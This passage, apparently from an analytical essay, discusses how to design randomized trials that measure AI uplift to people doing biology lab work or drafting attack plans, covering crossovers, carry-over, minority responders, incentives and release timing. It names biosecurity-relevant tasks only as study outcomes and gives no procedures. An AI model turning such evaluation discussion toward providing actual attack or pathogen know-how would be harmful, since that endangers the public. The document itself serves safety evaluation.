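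These figures assume that the first task does not affect the second. But people who start with the AI may learn something that helps them later without it, which statisticians call carry-over. Suppose the AI adds 4 points, and people who had it first keep 2 of those points on their second task. They will seem to have gained only 2 points, while people who had it second will seem to have gained 4. The average measured gain will be 3 points, a quarter less than the true gain. Researchers in drug trials can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but people don't forget a useful technique after a week's break. Researchers could ignore the second tasks and compare only the first ones, but they would then be comparing two separate groups again.

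Gupta and colleagues avoided carry-over from the AI model by having everyone in their crossover group start without it. These participants wrote an attack plan on the first day using a search engine, then revised it on the second day with the model. Two other groups worked only on the first day, one with the model and one without. This design allowed separate estimates of how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve a plan they already have.

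Nobody revised a plan without the model, so part of any improvement from revision could come from having a second day to work on it. Asking some people to revise their plans with only the search engine would have shown how much. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain only for radiological attacks. They calculated both kinds of gain by comparing averages, so a few people could have gained a lot in the other three fields without being detected.

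The two tasks in a crossover must also be equally difficult. If everyone did the harder task with the AI, the AI would seem less useful than it is. Randomly choosing which task each person does with the AI evens this out across the study, but an expert who has worked on one of the two topics before will still get different results for reasons unrelated to AI. Crossovers also take longer, so an eight-week laboratory trial would become a 16-week one and more people would drop out.

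A commenter replied to the critic that if researchers could find about 100 experts, ordinary random assignment would probably be enough, even if the experts' ability varied widely. This is true for a gain that most experts share. A trial with two groups of 50 has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.57 standard deviations. But if one expert in ten gains two standard deviations and the others gain nothing, the trial has only about a 15% chance of detecting the average effect. A crossover with the same 100 people would have about a 40% chance, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores and no carry-over. The commenter also suggested recruiting a narrower cohort, such as people two to five years past their doctorates, which would reduce the spread of scores and help either design.

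### Why one crossover per person is not enough

A crossover gives each person a score with AI and a score without it. Because the two scores come from different attempts, the difference between them reflects not only the effect of AI on that person but also luck, a good or bad day, and how well each task suited them.

In the hypothetical trial, five people in every 100 gain 4 points and the rest gain nothing. Suppose all 100 do a crossover, with a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's unaided scores. The researchers flag everyone who scores at least 3 points higher with the AI:

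| Tasks per person with AI and without it | Responders flagged, out of 5 | Others flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 of each | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 of each | 4.2 | 0.1 |

If each person does only one task of each kind, most of those who seem to have gained a lot gained nothing. With four of each, nearly everyone who seems to have gained a lot really did, because luck varies from task to task and averages out, while a lasting individual effect remains.

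Repeated crossovers estimate the AI's average effect on a person over many tasks, not its effect on any single attempt. They also assume that this effect stays fairly stable, but people may get better at using the AI during the study. Randomly ordering the tasks prevents this improvement from favouring one condition, but the effect can still change.

The method suits tasks that take hours, such as diagnosing why an experiment failed, but repeating an eight-week laboratory procedure eight times would be impractical. For such procedures, researchers could use short tasks to find likely responders, then invite them to a longer randomized trial.

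### Training people to use the AI

A participant may not benefit from the AI because it cannot help or because the participant does not know how to get help from it. An attacker with months to practise could become much better at using a chatbot than a participant with a few hours of training.

The four hours of training in the 2025 trial included self-paced exercises on features such as image analysis and on handling false answers, but the examples did not come from the study's tasks. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Some people hardly used the models, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less confident that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more confident that it would have helped.

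Neither uploads nor the volume of text predicted success at cell culture, but participants chose how much to use the AI, and this can hide a benefit. In a hypothetical example, able participants succeed 70% of the time and never send photographs. Less able participants succeed 50% of the time without photographs and 70% of the time with them, so they all send photographs. Both groups then succeed 70% of the time, so uploading has no relationship with success, even though it raised the less able participants' chances by 20 percentage points. Self-selection could also make the AI look more helpful than it is, since keen people might both use it more and work harder.

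To find out whether photographs help, researchers could remind a random half of the AI group to send them. Suppose the reminder raises the share of people who upload from 60% to 90%, and the success rate from 55% to 61%. If the reminder affects success only by making people upload, the gain for those it persuaded is

6 percentage points / 0.30 = 20 percentage points

That assumption would fail if the reminder also made people check their cells more often. Detecting a six-point rise would take about 1,060 people per group.

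Intensive training should change people's behaviour more than a reminder does, so it is more practical to assign at random. A study could have an internet-only group, an AI group with a short introduction, and an AI group with several weeks of practice on real laboratory problems. Comparing the two AI groups would show how much skill with the AI matters. The other two groups should spend equal time on other training, such as web research, so that extra preparation alone cannot explain the result.

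### Paying for success

*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect how well participants perform. A determined attacker would persist with a frustrating task, but people paid by the hour have little reason to. The 2025 trial paid participants by the hour and added a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", which may have rewarded them for staying to the end rather than for succeeding.

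A bonus for success could also increase the study's statistical power. At the 2025 trial's low completion rate, detecting a doubling of the odds would take about 400 people per group. If a bonus raised the internet-only group's completion rate to 20%, about 170 per group would be enough.

Researchers should offer the same bonus to both groups, with smaller payments for intermediate steps so that people who fall behind do not give up. A single prize for the best result would suit a study of the strongest performers, but it could discourage everyone else. Any bonus also makes cheating more tempting. Four of the 76 people in the 2025 trial's internet-only group admitted occasionally using AI for help with the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but more people might cheat if success paid several thousand dollars.

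### Recording what people actually did

Detailed records can show where the AI's help failed, but indirect records can be misleading. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio went back to the 2025 trial's notebooks and AI conversations. According to the trial's own records, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials for DNA assembly, and 56 requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

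But many people had requested several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part of the task was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The 41% is probably somewhat too high. People who succeeded had no reason to try again, so their last attempt was always correct, while someone who started with the right combination and later switched to a wrong one counts as having had no chance. Even so, the notebooks make it much harder to blame the result mainly on poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the trial.

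Future studies should record the materials and methods that people use in every attempt, along with their conversations with the AI, their web searches and the time they spend. They should also check whether the AI's advice was correct. Zhang and colleagues catalogued 28 kinds of behaviour in long computer-based tasks, including deferring to the models and working independently of them. Comparing people who received good advice with people who received bad advice is not a fair test, because people who ask better questions tend to get better answers. But researchers can use the records to decide which step to test next.

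### Giving everyone a start at each step

If most people fail early, hardly anyone reaches the later steps where the AI might help. In the earlier example, the AI doubled the pass rate at the last of four steps. Letting everyone attempt that step would cut the required sample from about 420 people per group to 42.

Researchers can arrange this by giving everyone the correct product of the previous step. Gupta and colleagues did something similar on paper by fixing the first few choices in each attack plan in advance, so nobody could fail at them.

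Another option is to let people try each step alone and help them past it if they haven't completed it by a set date. The 2025 trial did this for pipetting, its warm-up task, by letting anyone who had not reached the required standard by the tenth day move on. If researchers record who needed this help, they can use the same participants to study every step and to count how many people complete the whole procedure unaided.

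The date when participants get help should be the same for both groups. An early date gives more information about the later steps, but it underestimates how many people could eventually finish by themselves, because someone who gets help in the second week might have solved the problem alone in the fifth.

### Deciding the rules in advance

Before recruiting, researchers should write down the estimand, the screening test, the subgroups and the main outcome. If they care about a minority, they should choose a main outcome that gains in a minority can change. Gupta and colleagues' framework includes a reliability criterion, which is whether a model enables success "across users with a given frequency". An average score doesn't measure this. A study using this criterion should set the frequency in advance, for example at one user in 20.

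Researchers should also run a pilot without AI to check how difficult the tasks are. Hong and colleagues assumed that 58.5% of the internet-only group would manage DNA assembly, but only 18% did. If the true success rate was 18%, a pilot with 20 people would have had a 98% chance of producing fewer than eight successes. The pilot would have added weeks to the preparation, but it would almost certainly have shown that the assumption was far too optimistic.

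The plan should also specify which version of the AI participants will use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the version fixed. Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges in their interviews, and they consider only one of them native to language models, which is making sure that participants receive the AI system the study specified. The 2025 trial added new models as they came out. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Adding new models is closer to what an attacker would do, but it meant that the trial measured the effect of a changing mixture of models.

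Finally, STREAM recommends that reports make clear what a study can and cannot reliably detect. A study with 62 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting the 40-point gain if half of the participants are responders, but only about a 10% chance if a tenth are. Publishing both figures would make readers less likely to mistake a null result for evidence that nobody gained.

### Cost and timing

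The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR compares the total with the cost of two sets of biology test questions for AI models, which it puts at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It considers skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, a bigger constraint than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. It says adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

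Trials of experts will also need closer oversight when the research could be misused. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts at the laboratory bench, and METR recommends piloting expert studies now.

Timing is a more serious problem. AI companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after its training ends, which is too short for a trial lasting many weeks. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. METR therefore proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check whether the faster tests done before each release are reliable. It also suggests a continuous trial that recruits people as new models appear.

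A continuous trial would be particularly well suited to finding gains in a minority. Researchers could maintain a pool of people who had passed the screening, taken the baseline tests and practised with AI, then randomly assign some of them to each new model. Each time, they would also need to assign others to work without AI, because changes to the internet could affect results too. They would need a steady supply of new people, since those who had attempted the tasks before would do better the next time.

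Testing after release makes sense only if the company can still act on the result. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that controls access to the model can tighten the safeguards. It can't do that once anyone has been able to download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so the trial of such a model has to finish before release.
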